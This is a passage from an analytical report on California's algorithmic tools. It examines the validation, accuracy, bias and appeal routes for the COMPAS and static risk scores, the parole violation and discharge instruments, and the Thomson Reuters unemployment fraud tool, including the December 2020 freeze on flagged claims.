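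The same arithmetic applies to any score with a cutoff and some fact to check it against. If addiction were more common in one group than in another, a substance abuse scale would have the same conflict. But a needs scale is harder to check, because a "need" for cognitive behavioral treatment isn't an event that someone records, as a new arrest is. The closest equivalent is whether the person would do better with the treatment than without it, and nobody can observe both outcomes. Anyone auditing the scale for racial bias would first have to decide what counts as a correct answer, and the second report doesn't describe any attempt to do so.

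Recidivism prediction is also part of the priority rule. To get priority, a person must have both a high enough need and a high enough static risk score, so any unfairness in the static score affects who gets treatment, even if COMPAS measures needs perfectly.

### Evidence from California's prisons

The largest California study tested the risk scales that the department had decided not to rely on. In *An Analysis of Prisoner Reentry and Parole Risk Using COMPAS*, Zhang, Roberts and Farabee (2014) followed 91,334 people on parole for up to two years. The scales' area under the curve was 0.70 for any new arrest, which they considered acceptable, but lower for violent offenses. A simple model with four items from official records (gender, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests) predicted new arrests just as well. The long interview therefore added nothing measurable to the prediction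 of arrests, which supports the department's choice of a score built from records. The result doesn't directly show whether the interview is good at picking treatment.

Evidence on the needs scales is thinner, and much of it reaches the public through the company. Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* reports a 2010 California study in which Farabee and colleagues compared COMPAS with a rival questionnaire, the LSI-R. The correlations between matching scales ran from 0.48 to 0.64, which Northpointe called "very strong evidence" that its scales measure what they are supposed to. That description is generous, because the correlation for substance abuse was 0.53. The two substance abuse scales therefore shared only about 28 percent of their variation ($0.53^2$), and many people must have scored higher on one than on the other.

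The guide also describes a test on 6,485 Californians who were about to leave prison for the first time on their current term. Each needs scale on its own predicted a return to prison for a technical violation, which is a breach of parole rules rather than a new crime. The rate of return rose by 11 percent for each extra decile on the scale for work and education problems, and by 5 percent for each extra decile on the scale for substance abuse. If those increases compound steadily, people in the top decile for work and education problems return at about 2.5 times the rate of those in the bottom decile. For substance abuse, the ratio is about 1.6. Northpointe called the effects "fairly modest".

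A technical violation is also an awkward outcome for this purpose because parole agents help decide which breaches to pursue. Parole offices had access to COMPAS results from January 2007, so the scores may have influenced some of the outcomes they were meant to predict. Even a scale that predicts trouble may not help in choosing a program. A direct test would compare people who entered a program because of their scores with people who entered for other reasons. The State Auditor suggested nearly the same test in 2011. According to the California State Auditor's *Report 2013-406* (2013), the department had produced no plan for one by the following autumn.

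In 2019, the California State Auditor found that the department had last validated COMPAS in 2010, using data on people released between mid-2005 and mid-2009. That study found COMPAS generally adequate, although its prediction of violent crime fell below the minimum threshold. Since then, new laws had kept many people with less serious offenses out of state prison, and the share of people in custody for crimes against persons had risen from 59 percent in 2010 to 76 percent in 2017.

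The same audit found that the prisons often didn't act on the scores. Of the people released in the 2017–18 fiscal year, about 24,000 had a moderate or high risk of reoffending and a moderate or high need for at least one program. Only about 9,000 of them had ever been in one, and the other 62 percent had no need met. Auditors also reviewed 19 people whom three prisons had placed in programs and concluded that 15 should not have had priority. Seven of the 15 had both a low risk and a low need. More than 700 people with higher risks and needs were waiting at the same prisons. An internal department document from March 2018 called the waiting list "useless" for assigning people to programs because it didn't account for rehabilitation factors such as the COMPAS score.

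The audit also compared recidivism among people released in 2015–16. Of those who had completed at least half of the cognitive behavioral programs they needed, 25 percent had a new conviction within two years, compared with 24 percent of those whom the prisons had assigned to none of the programs they needed. The audit found no overall benefit after adjusting for age, race, education, crime risk and prison. Results were better in some subgroups, notably people with a high risk of violent crime, but checking many subgroups will produce a few good results by chance.

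The audit found that the complete process, from interview to assessment to class, had no demonstrated effect on recidivism at the time. It would be wrong to blame COMPAS alone. The scores may have sent people to the wrong classes, or the classes may have been poor. Of 180 curricula at ten prisons, 31 had no recognized evidence behind them. The department's deputy director thought that treatment in prison was not enough without follow-up in the community.

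The California State Auditor's *Report 2018-113 Recommendations*, an undated status page, lists the department as having fully implemented the recommendations on waiting lists, on assigning people according to policy, and on an outside evaluation of the programs. But the first recommendation, to validate COMPAS and the static score by January 2020 and at least every five years after that, is still marked "Pending".

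### The safeguards in the second report

In the second report, the corrections department calls COMPAS "validated" and says it "periodically commissions independent researchers" to conduct validation studies. The COMPAS entry gives no date, author or result for any of them. In 2019, the department had no formal rule for when to revalidate, and nine years had passed since the last study. The department may have commissioned one since, but its entry on the static score mentions a revalidation by the University of California, Irvine, and it would probably have mentioned one for COMPAS too. The California State Auditor's *Recommendations Not Fully Implemented After One Year* (2026) does not show whether COMPAS was revalidated, because it covers only audits from June 2022 onward.

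The research the department cited is a RAND Corporation report on prison assessments in general. The department says the report does not directly compare tools such as COMPAS. The entry omits the study of 91,334 Californians on parole and the 2019 audit. The department listed that audit as research in its entry for the static score, and the audit's findings on outdated validation apply equally to COMPAS.

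Under the heading for audits of accuracy, bias and discrimination, the department mentions "several strategies" but no audit. It does describe continuous testing of whether different interviewers get the same result for the same person. This is useful because a biased interviewer can distort the answers, but the department published no results. Even when interviewers agree, the answers may be false. In 2011, staff could not verify most of what people told them, and people may exaggerate their problems to get into a program or understate them to look less troubled. Northpointe's product has a scale for detecting lies and a test for random answers, but the department doesn't say in its entry whether California uses them.

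The department also presents the static score as a "second opinion", to see whether the two scores align. But the scores measure different things. Someone with a long record may have no drug problem, for example. Both scores can therefore be right when they disagree, and agreement between them is not much evidence that either is right.

The override is, at least on paper, the most useful protection the department claims. The department says it teaches staff never to treat the score as the only factor, and a counselor who thinks a score misrepresents someone can change it. The entry has no figures on how often counselors do this or in which direction, which would help show whether they exercise independent judgment. The department also lists the override as its process for contesting a score, but only staff can use it. The entry describes no way for the person in prison to see the score, correct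 an answer or appeal.

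## The prison risk score and the parole tools built on it

The California Static Risk Assessment, the other score that counselors use to decide who gets into a class, needs no interview. Software calculates a number from 1 to 5 using a person's age, gender, and California Department of Justice criminal record. After release, parole staff use the number to decide how closely to supervise the person. Two other calculations also use it. One suggests a response when a person breaks a parole rule, and the other recommends whether to keep the person on parole. The corrections department reported these two calculations together as the Parole Violation and Disposition Tracking System.

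### From a criminal record to a number

The California Code of Regulations' *California Static Risk Assessment* (2010) defines the score and labels each number: 1 is low risk, 2 is moderate, 3 is "High Risk Drug", 4 is "High Risk Property" and 5 is "High Risk Violence". The inputs include age, gender, convictions, and violations of a sentence or of supervision. The rule describes all of these as indicators that do not change, which is true of past convictions but not of age. Finishing a class or finding a job does not affect the score.

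Susan Turner, a criminologist at the University of California, Irvine, helped develop the score. As Turner (2018), in *Moving California Corrections from an Offense- to Risk-Based System*, describes it, the calculation works roughly like this:

1. The software counts a person's past convictions in twenty categories, such as murder and manslaughter, property crimes and drug crimes.
2. It weights the counts to produce three totals, one for violent felonies, one for property and violent felonies, and one for any felony.
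3. It sorts people in a fixed order. Those with the highest violence totals get a 5. Of the rest, those with a high property-and-violence total get a 4. The any-felony total then divides everyone who is left among 3, 2 and 1.

The Public Safety Risk Assessment Clearinghouse's one-page profile, *California Static Risk Assessment (CSRA)*, lists 22 items, which is consistent with twenty kinds of conviction plus age and gender. It also describes the tool as not proprietary, so the state can't cite a vendor's trade secrets as a reason for withholding the weights, as it could with COMPAS. The second report doesn't give the weights.

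Because of the sorting order, a 5 is not the top of a single scale. Turner's article gives the share of people who had a new conviction within three years of release:

| Score | Share of people released | Any felony | Drug felony | Property felony | Violent felony |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, low | 22% | 18% | 9% | 5% | 4% |
| 2, moderate | 33% | 31% | 16% | 10% | 7% |
| 3, high drug | 9% | 46% | 30% | 13% | 8% |
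| 4, high property | 19% | 45% | 18% | 24% | 8% |
| 5, high violence | 17% | 41% | 16% | 15% | 15% |

People with a score of 5 were somewhat less likely than people with a 3 or a 4 to be convicted of a new felony of any kind, but about twice as likely to be convicted of a violent one.

### How well the score predicts

The corrections department wanted a risk score for everyone in prison or on parole, but its data systems lacked education and drug-use records for some of them. Irvine's researchers therefore copied the design of a Washington State tool that relied on records alone, and department officials judged the two states' prison populations similar enough to use it. Sawyer (2013), in *2 Studies Help CDCR Judge Inmate Risk Level*, an article for a newspaper written by people in San Quentin prison, dates the work to October 2007 through January 2008 and gives the sample as 103,603 people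 released in the 2002–03 fiscal year. The researchers built the score on a random half of the sample and tested it on the other half, which is the source of the table above.

They measured accuracy with the area under the curve, which researchers also used for COMPAS. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. Turner calls the result "moderately predictive" and in line with other tools, but doesn't give the number. If a tie between two people counts as half a correct ranking, the table gives a rough estimate for the five-level score of a little over 0.6 for any felony conviction and about the same for a violent one. The three underlying totals are probably more accurate, since reducing them to five levels discards detail, but the rules on supervision and parole violations use the five levels.

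According to the table, 170 of every 1,000 people released would have a 5, the top category. About 26 of them would be convicted of a violent felony within three years and 144 would not, so about 85 percent of the 5s would be false alerts. Another 54 people with lower scores would be convicted of a violent felony, so the top category misses about two out of three of those convicted. The false positive rate is about 16 percent (144 of the 920 people with no violent conviction).

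The score still has some predictive value. People with a 5 are convicted of violent crimes at more than double the rate of everyone else (15 percent against 6.5), and some violent crimes never lead to a conviction. But "High Risk Violence" is an alarming label for a group in which most people have no such conviction three years later. The state legislator who had called for an investigation of the score's use told Turner when they met that he was very supportive of risk tools as long as they were 100 percent accurate.

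The sources also differ on what the score predicts. The state's rule and the corrections department's entry both describe the outcome as a felony *arrest* within three years of release to parole. Turner writes that the department chose *conviction* as the most appropriate measure while the researchers were developing the tool. The researchers evidently tested both, because Sawyer reports that the score predicted arrests better than convictions. The official description therefore uses the outcome that the score predicts better, although an arrest is weaker evidence of a crime than a conviction.

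According to Sawyer's summary of the Irvine study, white people and "others" were more likely than Black and Hispanic people to fall in the low-risk group. But within the high-risk drug and violence groups, people of different races were about equally likely to reoffend. The makers of COMPAS relied on similar evidence in the Florida dispute. The finding about reoffending does not show whether Black and Hispanic people who do not reoffend get a high score more often, which was ProPublica's complaint.

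### Old data and an unclear revalidation

The people in the Irvine sample left prison more than twenty years ago, and state parole has changed a great deal since. In 2011, a reform called Realignment moved many people whose latest offense was neither serious nor violent from state parole to county supervision. Turner and a colleague applied the new rules to people released in 2005 and 2006 and found that the group with less serious latest offenses was more likely to be rearrested. About 80 percent of those who would have gone to the counties had a new arrest within three years, compared with 71 percent of those who would have stayed on state parole.

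More recent figures suggest that the meaning of each score has changed. The table implies that about 34 percent of people released in 2002–03 had a felony conviction within three years, and about 8 percent had a violent one. *Review of the 2024 Comprehensive Risk Assessments (CRA)* (Tehrani 2025) reports rates of 22.1 percent and 7.4 percent for people released in 2019–20 without a discretionary decision. The comparison is rough because the groups differ and the pandemic slowed the courts. But even if the score ranks people as well as ever, a 3 or a 4 could now mean a much lower chance of a new felony conviction than it did when the researchers set the cutoffs.

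A validation study on recent releases would settle this. According to San Quentin News' *State Auditor Reports CDCR Has Been Unsuccessful in Rehabilitation Needs*, the 2019 audit found that the static score was last reviewed in 2013. In the second report, the corrections department writes that Irvine "completed the CSRA revalidation of the automation scoring program", but it gives no date, sample or result.

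The odd wording may describe something less than a validation study. Elsewhere in the same entry, the department says that it and Irvine would each run the algorithm separately before an update to make sure the output is accurate. This check catches programming errors, but it can't show whether people with a 5 go on to commit more violence, because the two runs would match even if the formula had no predictive value. If the "revalidation" was only this check, the score may not have been tested against real outcomes since 2013. If it was a proper study, the department has newer accuracy figures and left them out. The California State Auditor's "Pending" mark doesn't show which it was, because that recommendation covers COMPAS and the static score together.

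### The violation instrument

The first of the two parole calculations is the Parole Violation Decision-Making Instrument. The department developed it because revocations were filling the prisons. In 2005, about two-thirds of people on parole went back to prison on a revocation within three years, and agents were thought to punish similar violations differently. Its stated purpose, in the California Code of Regulations' *Parole Violation Decision-Making Instrument* (2010), is to let staff impose "proportionate and consistent sanctions".

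The instrument is essentially a grid with two main inputs. One is the static score, which the form fills in automatically when an agent enters the person's prison number. The other is the severity of the violation, on a scale from 1 to 4 that the department developed with the state's Department of Justice and the parole board. The grid raises the response for some people with sex offenses. The form then displays one of five levels, which the California Code of Regulations' *Utilization of the Parole Violation Decision-Making Instrument* describes with examples:

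| Response level | What it can involve |
|---|---|
| Least Intensive | A verbal reprimand, a curfew or more reporting |
| Moderately Intensive | Community service, more urine tests or a structured program |
| Most Intensive A | Drug treatment in custody or mental health services |
| Most Intensive B | The agent recommends revoking parole |
| Most Intensive C | The instrument recommends revoking parole |

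An agent who disagrees can choose a different level but has to record "stabilizing" factors (such as a steady job) or "destabilizing" ones (such as worsening addiction). Under the rule, an override should not move the response by more than one level. A supervisor then picks the level for the parole unit, explaining in writing if it differs from the agent's, and an administrator can change it again. The person on parole receives a printed copy of the form within ten working days after the final decision. This is more disclosure than the department describes for COMPAS.

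Revocation is less severe than it was when the department designed the grid. Under Realignment, judges handle most revocations and can impose up to 180 days in a county jail, but most people no longer return to state prison for a parole violation.

### What agents did with it

The department first tried the instrument at four sites, in Chula Vista, the San Fernando Valley, Santa Maria and Stockton. In 2009, the NIJ Journal, a federal criminal justice magazine, reported early feedback from agents that the recommended sanctions seemed appropriate in most cases. It also reported that the Los Angeles police union had filed a formal complaint against further use of the instrument.

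Irvine's evaluation of the pilot was less encouraging. Turner writes that agents did not follow the instrument about a third of the time, and that they often blamed a lack of local treatment options. Sometimes they revoked parole when the instrument had recommended a milder sanction. Agents also told the researchers that they had a sanction in mind before they entered any data. If the instrument recommended a different one, they picked stabilizing or destabilizing factors until the recommendation matched.

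The two reasons agents chose most often for harsher responses were a chronic pattern of violations and a link between the violation and the person's earlier crimes. But the static score already summarizes the criminal record, so an agent who cites earlier crimes counts them twice. Turner took this as a sign that agents did not believe the score captured criminal behavior accurately.

The pilot did not make agents' responses more consistent or reduce the share of people who went back to prison. People reoffended at about the same rate whether agents handled their violations with the instrument or in the usual way.

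In the second report, the corrections department cites Irvine's process evaluation as its research on the instrument. It lists "a consistent application of risk-based decision-making rules" among the benefits but omits all of the evaluation's findings. The evaluation covered a four-site pilot in the tool's first year, so it is a poor guide to how agents use the tool now. The department says it monitors departures through an "Override/Underride Report", which should contain the current rate, but it published no figures from that report.

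### The discharge calculation

The other parole calculation is part of a form that agents fill out when someone is considered for release from parole. The calculation combines scores for housing, employment, compliance with parole conditions and "pro social factors" with the static score, the supervision level and, for sex offenses, the separate Static-99 scale. The result is either "Retain on Parole" or "Discharge". Agents can override it if they write a justification, and other staff or the parole board review the decision later.

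The static score probably counts twice here too, because a score of 5 puts a person in the strictest supervision class, and the calculation uses both the score and the supervision level. The size of the effect depends on the weights, which the California Department of Technology did not publish.

The corrections department cites no research on the discharge calculation. Its accuracy test confirms that the recommendation is correct "based on the Parole Dynamic Profile ratings", meaning that the software adds up the ratings properly. The entry gives no evidence that people with a "Discharge" recommendation do better after parole than those recommended for retention.

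### One wrong conviction, several decisions

Suppose a man in prison has an accurate record of drug and theft convictions that would give him a risk score of 2. Years ago, a county mistakenly reported that he had also been convicted of a violent felony, though the court had dismissed the charge. The false conviction would push his violence total over the cutoff, and the software would give him a 5.

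A score of 5 first affects people while they are still in prison. The department excludes everyone with that score from its Male and Female Community Reentry Programs, which let people serve the last part of their sentences outside prison. The entry mentions no override for this rule. Turner wrote in 2018 that the department did not make decisions based on the score alone, but a 5 is apparently enough to exclude someone from these programs.

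On release, he becomes "High Control" for parole supervision. The same would happen if he had no score, because the California Code of Regulations' *Determination of Highest Control or Risk Classification* (2011) requires staff to treat a missing score as a 5 at release and supply a real one within five business days.

A few months later, he misses an appointment. The instrument combines the low severity of this violation with his score of 5, which may produce a stricter response than a score of 2 would have. His agent then sees a violent felony in the record and cites a pattern of criminal behavior to raise the response another level. Closer supervision also makes the agent more likely to notice the next missed appointment. Supervision violations are among the inputs to the static score, so the false conviction could eventually help produce true entries that support a high score.

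At the discharge review, the man's score and his supervision level both count against him, even if he has a job and a stable home. The agent could override the recommendation, but would first need a reason to doubt the record.

Missing records cause the opposite error, as has already happened in California. Before Realignment, the state placed some people with low or moderate scores on "non-revocable parole", without the usual conditions. The software could not read older convictions that existed only in manual files, and state staff did not know this. As a result, the department released people who did not qualify onto non-revocable parole, and had to rescore them and return them to regular supervision.

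### Why the appeal goes to the county

A person who wants to challenge an automated score must appeal to the county that reported their criminal history to the state's Department of Justice. The corrections department writes that it "cannot change automated CSRA scores".

There is some logic to this, though it sounds like a bureaucratic runaround. A fixed formula calculates the score from the record, which the prison did not create. If a counselor changed the man's 5 to a 2, the false conviction would remain in the state's files, and the next automatic calculation would produce a 5 again. The county has the court papers that show what happened, and once it corrects the entry, every agency that uses the record benefits.

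But this route works only for mistakes in the record. A county has no control over software that puts a correct conviction in the wrong category, or over a formula with outdated cutoffs. The route also can't help someone whose record and score are both correct but who is now far less dangerous than the score suggests. The department's entry describes no appeal for any of these cases.

Even for a plain mistake in the record, the entry doesn't mention a deadline for the county's answer, a way to suspend the man's reentry exclusion in the meantime, or a requirement that staff recalculate his score after a correction. If several counties contributed to his record, he also has to work out which one made the mistake, possibly while in prison.

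Turner writes that the software can score about 95 percent of people automatically. Staff calculate the rest by hand, usually because part of the record is not in electronic form. Only people scored by hand can dispute their scores through the department's ordinary appeal process, so whether someone can appeal usually depends on whether part of their record is on paper.

### Do these systems assess rehabilitative needs?

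In the second report's executive summary, the technology department says all three corrections systems "assess rehabilitative needs", but only COMPAS does. A list of past convictions can't show whether someone has a drug problem today or needs help finding work.

The phrase is somewhat defensible for the static score, because prisons use the score to decide who gets into rehabilitation programs first. The California State Auditor also mentioned the score in a recommendation about tools for assessing needs. The discharge calculation at least considers housing and employment, although it uses them to decide whether parole should continue, not to arrange help. The phrase fits the violation instrument worst, because that instrument recommends sanctions, up to the loss of a person's freedom. Turner notes that it doesn't specifically recommend drug treatment even for drug violations.

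The individual entries describe this fairly openly. But a legislator who read only the summary would think the state had disclosed three systems for matching people with services, when two of them help determine supervision and punishment.

The claim that the static score acts as a "second opinion" on COMPAS is also doubtful. The two measure different things, and the department adopted the static score because officials wanted a "plug in" or replacement for the *risk* scales in COMPAS.

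Prisons also do not use the two scores to check each other. Priority for a program depends on both, so someone with a serious drug problem and a static score of 1 loses priority. The department describes no step in which someone reviews a case because the scores disagree.

### The case for consistency

The department's best argument for all of these tools is that the alternative is individual judgment, which has its own problems. Before the violation instrument, two people who broke the same rule could get a reprimand from one agent and a revocation from another. Turner cites research in which statistical tools predicted better than unaided professional judgment. A formula also gives the same answer whenever it is given the same facts. An auditor can check whether it treats a group unfairly by rerunning it on thousands of cases, which is much harder to do with an agent's instincts.

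The department's argument for calculating the static score by computer is convincing. The software applies the same weights to everyone, and the department is surely right that scoring each person by hand would be slower and less reliable. But the argument is weaker as a defense of how the score is then used, because a consistent score doesn't guarantee consistent treatment. In the pilot, every agent had the same grid, and their responses were no more uniform than before.

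The department could make treatment more uniform by restricting overrides, but an override is the quickest protection for someone like the man with the false conviction. An agent who sees the court papers can choose a milder response that day, while the county may take months to fix the record. The rule limiting an override to one level is a compromise. It stops an agent from turning a reprimand into a revocation on a hunch, but it limits how far the agent can correct for a score that is wrong by three points.

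## Thomson Reuters fraud detection in unemployment insurance

The employment department's fraud tool affects many more people than the prison and parole systems do. The department uses it to check new unemployment insurance claims for stolen identities and other signs of fraud, and an alert can delay money that someone without a job needs for rent. In December 2020, the department stopped payments on more than a million claims that the software had flagged, and over half of them were legitimate.

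### From claim to alert

The department's entry in the California Department of Technology inventory describes a process with roughly five steps:

1. The software compares a claim with records from outside the department.
2. It applies rules based on the state's unemployment insurance code, produces alerts and a risk score, and sorts the claim into a high, medium or low category.
3. Risky claims become leads for investigators or a reason to ask the claimant for more documents.
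4. An employee reviews the output.
5. If the department finds the person ineligible, the person can take the case to an administrative law judge.

The entry lists three kinds of data: basic personal details such as name and address, criminal records, and the location of mobile devices. It doesn't explain what the last two are for. The criminal records probably help identify claimants in custody, who generally can't get benefits because they aren't available for work. According to the February 2025 edition of the California Employment Development Department's *Fraud Tools Assessment*, a report to the Legislature, the tool checks mailing addresses and whether a claimant is in a county jail or federal prison. The location data may help to spot claims from unexpected places, but neither document confirms this.

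Matching names against jail records produces many false leads. The California Employment Development Department's *Fraud Deterrence and Detection Report* (2022) describes a second filter for incarceration matches, called a "strong match protocol". Apparently only 7 percent of the matches in 2021 passed it, and the department then disqualified half of those. If so, about 96 of every 100 initial matches did not lead to disqualification. The report's wording is imprecise, though, and the figures may combine Thomson Reuters' matches with those from state prison data.

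Much of the outside data comes from CLEAR, Thomson Reuters' database for investigators. According to the Electronic Privacy Information Center's *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024) against the company, CLEAR holds billions of records from more than 60 sources, including social media and the identifying part of credit reports.

EPIC also cites a design document for the version that Washington, D.C., bought for its welfare programs. That version scored people from 0 to 100 based on the number and severity of alerts about them or others in their household. One alert went off when someone traveled 25 miles or more to shop at a big box store. California's rules for unemployment claims must be different, but the California Employment Development Department hasn't published them. An earlier edition of its *Fraud Tools Assessment*, with figures up to 2022,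 does list features, including alerts for claimants who share a home, email or internet address. Members of a fraud ring may share an address, but families and roommates do too.

The Legislative Analyst's Office, a nonpartisan agency that advises lawmakers, found in *Improving California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (2022) that judges overturned about half of the department's decisions when workers appealed, compared with less than a quarter in the rest of the country. These figures cover denials of every kind, so they don't measure the fraud tool. Workers can appeal only after a denial, so someone still waiting for the department to check a driver's license can't yet appeal.

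### The December 2020 freeze

During the pandemic, the federal government paid for a temporary program that covered self-employed people and lacked the usual safeguards against fraud. Criminals used stolen identities to file claims in bulk. California's Employment Development Department (EDD) once had software from a company called Pondera that might have helped. According to the California Senate Republican Caucus' *EDD Systemic Failure Timeline* (2024), an opposition document that relies on local television reporting, the department won a federal grant for the software in 2013 but dropped the software in 2016 because it cost about $2 million a year.

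Thomson Reuters bought Pondera in March 2020. In October, the California Employment Development Department began using ID.me, which verifies people's identities before they can file online. In December, the department hired Thomson Reuters to check the claims it had already accepted. The department said in a letter to the State Auditor that this review covered 9.7 million claims (California Employment Development Department, 2021).

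The department stopped payments on the flagged claims between Christmas and New Year's without warning the claimants. On a Sunday in January, it announced that it had suspended an unspecified number of accounts. People had to prove their identity through ID.me or lose their accounts. Blake Hall, who ran ID.me, told CBS Sacramento in *1.4 Million Virus Unemployment Claims Suspended In California* that verification requests unexpectedly rose by 300 percent after the announcement. Those who succeeded in proving their identity went several weeks without benefits during the process.

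The Legislative Analyst's Office noted that the department could have notified people first and given them 30 days to respond. No account of the freeze describes an employee reviewing each claim before payments stopped, and at five minutes per claim, reviewing 1.1 million claims would have taken more than 90,000 hours. The safeguard described in the 2026 entry, human review of all the tool's output, was therefore almost certainly absent in 2020.

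Several figures for the freeze are in circulation, and they count different things:

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 3.5 million | All claims that the department called potentially fraudulent |
| Nearly 2 million | Those among the 3.5 million that it had already disqualified |
| 1.4 million | Claims on which it suspended payment |
| 1.1 million | Suspended claims in the Legislative Analyst's account |
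| More than 600,000 | Suspended claims that later proved legitimate |

Thomson Reuters flagged 1.4 million claimants, not 3.5 million, according to the California Employment Development Department's letter. The Department credited its own manual identity checks with stopping 1.6 million claims before payment, and these probably make up most of the claims it had already disqualified. Of the 1.4 million claimants, more than 1.2 million had to verify their identity and more than 150,000 had other eligibility questions. The Legislative Analyst's figure of 1.1 million probably covers only the identity cases, since everyone counted in it had to prove their identity. Neither document explains the remaining difference of about 100,000.

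Johnson wrote in 2026 that the system had paused benefits for 600,000 people. That is the number of claims later confirmed as legitimate, and the department paused nearly twice as many. CalMatters had given both numbers correctly in 2025, although its article opened by saying the state had *denied* benefits to the 600,000. Johnson's error makes the freeze look smaller and hides how often the alerts were wrong.

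### How many of the alerts were false

On the Legislative Analyst's figures, the share of false alerts was at least

$$\frac{600{,}000}{1{,}100{,}000} \approx 55\%$$

This is a minimum for two reasons. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *LAO Report Overview* (2022), written a month after the longer study, puts the number of legitimate claims at "more than" 600,000. The other 500,000 claims were also not all fraudulent. The Legislative Analyst objected to the department counting a claim under the regular state program as fraud whenever the worker did not confirm their identity. Many workers had already used up their benefits and had little reason to respond, while others may have tried to send documents and given up.

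A claimant's failure to respond to the department was weak evidence of fraud, since an eligible worker could understandably have given up. At one point in the pandemic, each of the department's field offices had about 450 pounds of unopened mail, and fewer than 1 percent of callers reached an employee. Over the course of the pandemic, the department disqualified 3.4 million claims because claimants hadn't responded to its requests, mostly for identity documents. About 200,000 of those claimants appealed, and the appeals board sided with them 78 percent of the time. The rate for all 3.4 million may be much lower, because people with good cases are more likely to appeal.

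The share of false alerts would be 64 percent if a fifth of the 500,000 unverified claims were legitimate, and 77 percent if half were. Some verified claims may also have been fraudulent, which would lower the share, because proving your identity doesn't prove that you are out of work, and a skilled impostor might have fooled ID.me. But most of the alerts concerned identity, so an identity check was a reasonable test of them.

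The department's own figures point to a similar result. It later credited the tool with preventing 703,378 fraudulent claims in 2020. The tool was in use only in December of that year, so these claims almost certainly come from the review that suspended 1.4 million claims. The department did not count the other 700,000 or so as fraud, so even if all 703,378 were fraudulent, about half of the alerts were false.

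EPIC misuses the term "accuracy rate" for the 46 percent of flagged claims that nobody had confirmed as legitimate. Accuracy would also count the millions of honest claims that the tool left alone. The false positive rate, which is the share of honest claims that were flagged, does count them and so looks much better. If all 500,000 unverified claims were fraudulent and the tool missed no other fraud, about 9.2 million of the 9.7 million claims reviewed were honest, and the 600,000 mistakes were about 6.5 percent of those. The rate was somewhat higher if some of the unverified claims were honest too. Thomson Reuters could have said that the tool flagged roughly one honest claimant in 15, even though the department found that more than half of the people it had cut off were honest.

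### The fraud the department was trying to stop

The department had good reason to act. The administration estimated that pandemic unemployment fraud in California totaled about $20 billion, including some $18.7 billion in the temporary federal programs, which the state's regular safeguards did not cover. *Unemployment Insurance* (2022), a report by the federal audit office, GAO, found evidence of substantial fraud nationwide but no reliable measure of its full extent.

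In comments on the department's letter, the State Auditor mostly criticized the department for acting too late. By December 2020, the department had paid about $10.4 billion on roughly 597,000 claims that it now considered potentially fraudulent. It paid $810 million on claims linked to people in prison or jail. The department said it had noticed the surge in fraud about four months before the review. By the time it flagged the suspicious claims, it had already paid $19.5 billion on them, which a freeze could not recover.

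The regular state program had much less fraud. The department estimated $1.3 billion, but the Legislative Analyst's Office thought the true amount might be as little as $100 million because the estimate included people who had simply not replied.

Claims about how much the software saved vary widely. In a press release, Thomson Reuters (2021) said its product had helped California identify and prevent up to $60 billion in fraud. Nancy Farias, the department's director, told lawmakers in February 2022 that the state had stopped $120 billion in fraud attempts over the previous two years (KPBS, 2022). But the earlier *Fraud Tools Assessment* attributes $6.1 billion for 2020 and $4.4 billion for 2021 to the Thomson Reuters tool, and $42 billion to all the methods in its totals.

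Some of the gap may come from ID.me. The California Employment Development Department wrote that the totals included ID.me, but the entries for the other methods already add up to exactly those totals. The totals therefore include no dollar value for the 2.6 million potentially fraudulent claims that ID.me reportedly blocked. Any such value would be speculative because it depends on how long each claim would have lasted if nobody had stopped it.

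Farias gave her figure while the governor was asking for tens of millions of dollars to keep using fraud-prevention software. The Legislative Analyst's Office urged lawmakers to reject the request, arguing that much of the fraud prevention had done more harm than good. The two positions are partly about different programs, and a broad freeze is easier to defend in an emergency program where many claims used stolen identities than in the regular program, where the office thinks fraud normally affects less than 1 percent of claims.

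### One product line with several names

The department did not call its tool "Fraud Detect" in 2020, so determining whether the 2026 inventory describes the same product requires tracing the tool's earlier names. Pondera's original system was FraudCaster. Thomson Reuters combined Pondera's software with the CLEAR database and announced the result in April 2021 as ID Risk Analytics, which it said California was already using. The department's 2022 fraud report lists "Identity Risk Analytics (IDRA) & Fraud Caster" among its tools. The California Employment Development Department's *Fraud Deterrence and Detection Activities* (2023) describes a continuing partnership with Pondera. The February 2025 assessment uses the names Pondera and CLEAR and dates the tool's introduction to December 2020.

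The 2026 entry names "UI Fraud Detect" but describes its function as "identity risk analytics" that compare claims with third-party data. EPIC believes that FraudCaster, Fraud Detect and ID Risk Analytics use the same underlying system, although Thomson Reuters has listed the last two as separate products. The vendor, the described function and the record of use suggest that the department has continuously used a single product line, though no document explicitly equates the 2020 and 2026 versions.

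The 55 percent figure is evidence about the December 2020 review, and the current share of false alerts could be much lower or higher because the tool's rules and role have changed. In January 2022, the department and Thomson Reuters recalibrated the alerts to affect fewer legitimate claimants. The tool now checks new claims instead of screening millions of old ones at once. ID.me took over most of the identity check for people who apply online, though the department planned to replace it with a competitor, Socure, in 2025. For online claims, the Thomson Reuters tool looks mainly for other risks. It also helps staff check identities on paper and telephone claims.

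### What the tool stops now

The department's count of fraudulent claims prevented with the tool fell from 703,378 in 2020 to 247,220 in 2021 and 50,725 in 2022. In the first nine months of 2024, it was 5,526. The February 2025 edition allows a comparison with the department's other checks on unemployment claims over the same nine months:

| Method | Claims stopped | Estimated fraud prevented |
|---|---|---|
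| Internal identity checks | 44,376 | $149.5 million |
| Several claims from one address | 31,115 | $153.5 million |
| Thomson Reuters tool | 5,526 | $19.3 million |
| State prison, hospital and juvenile records | 525 | $2.4 million |

If the categories don't overlap, the tool accounts for about 7 percent of the claims and 6 percent of the money. The department estimates that ID.me blocked another 7,028 people before they could file. The law requires an assessment every year, so a later edition should complete the figures for 2024.

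These numbers are weaker evidence against the tool than they seem. The federal programs that attracted most of the fraud ended in 2021, so there was less fraud to catch. The number of frauds credited to each tool also depends on the order of the checks, because a claim that ID.me blocks never reaches Thomson Reuters. The department did not publish the more useful figure, the number of frauds that the tool caught and the other methods would have missed.

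It also did not publish how many honest people the tool flagged. Fraud is rare in the regular state program, so even with a low false positive rate, most of the tool's alerts could be false. The recalibration may have reduced that rate considerably, but outsiders cannot check.

The California Employment Development Department designed a suitable test of the tool. For the earlier assessment, it had the consulting firm Accenture compare the tool's results with the department's final decisions, using a confusion matrix. This table sorts claims into four groups: fraud the tool caught, fraud it missed, honest claims it flagged and honest claims it did not flag. Those four counts are enough to calculate the false positive rate and the share of false alerts, but the department published none of them. It concluded only that the tool had met needs that its other processes did not.

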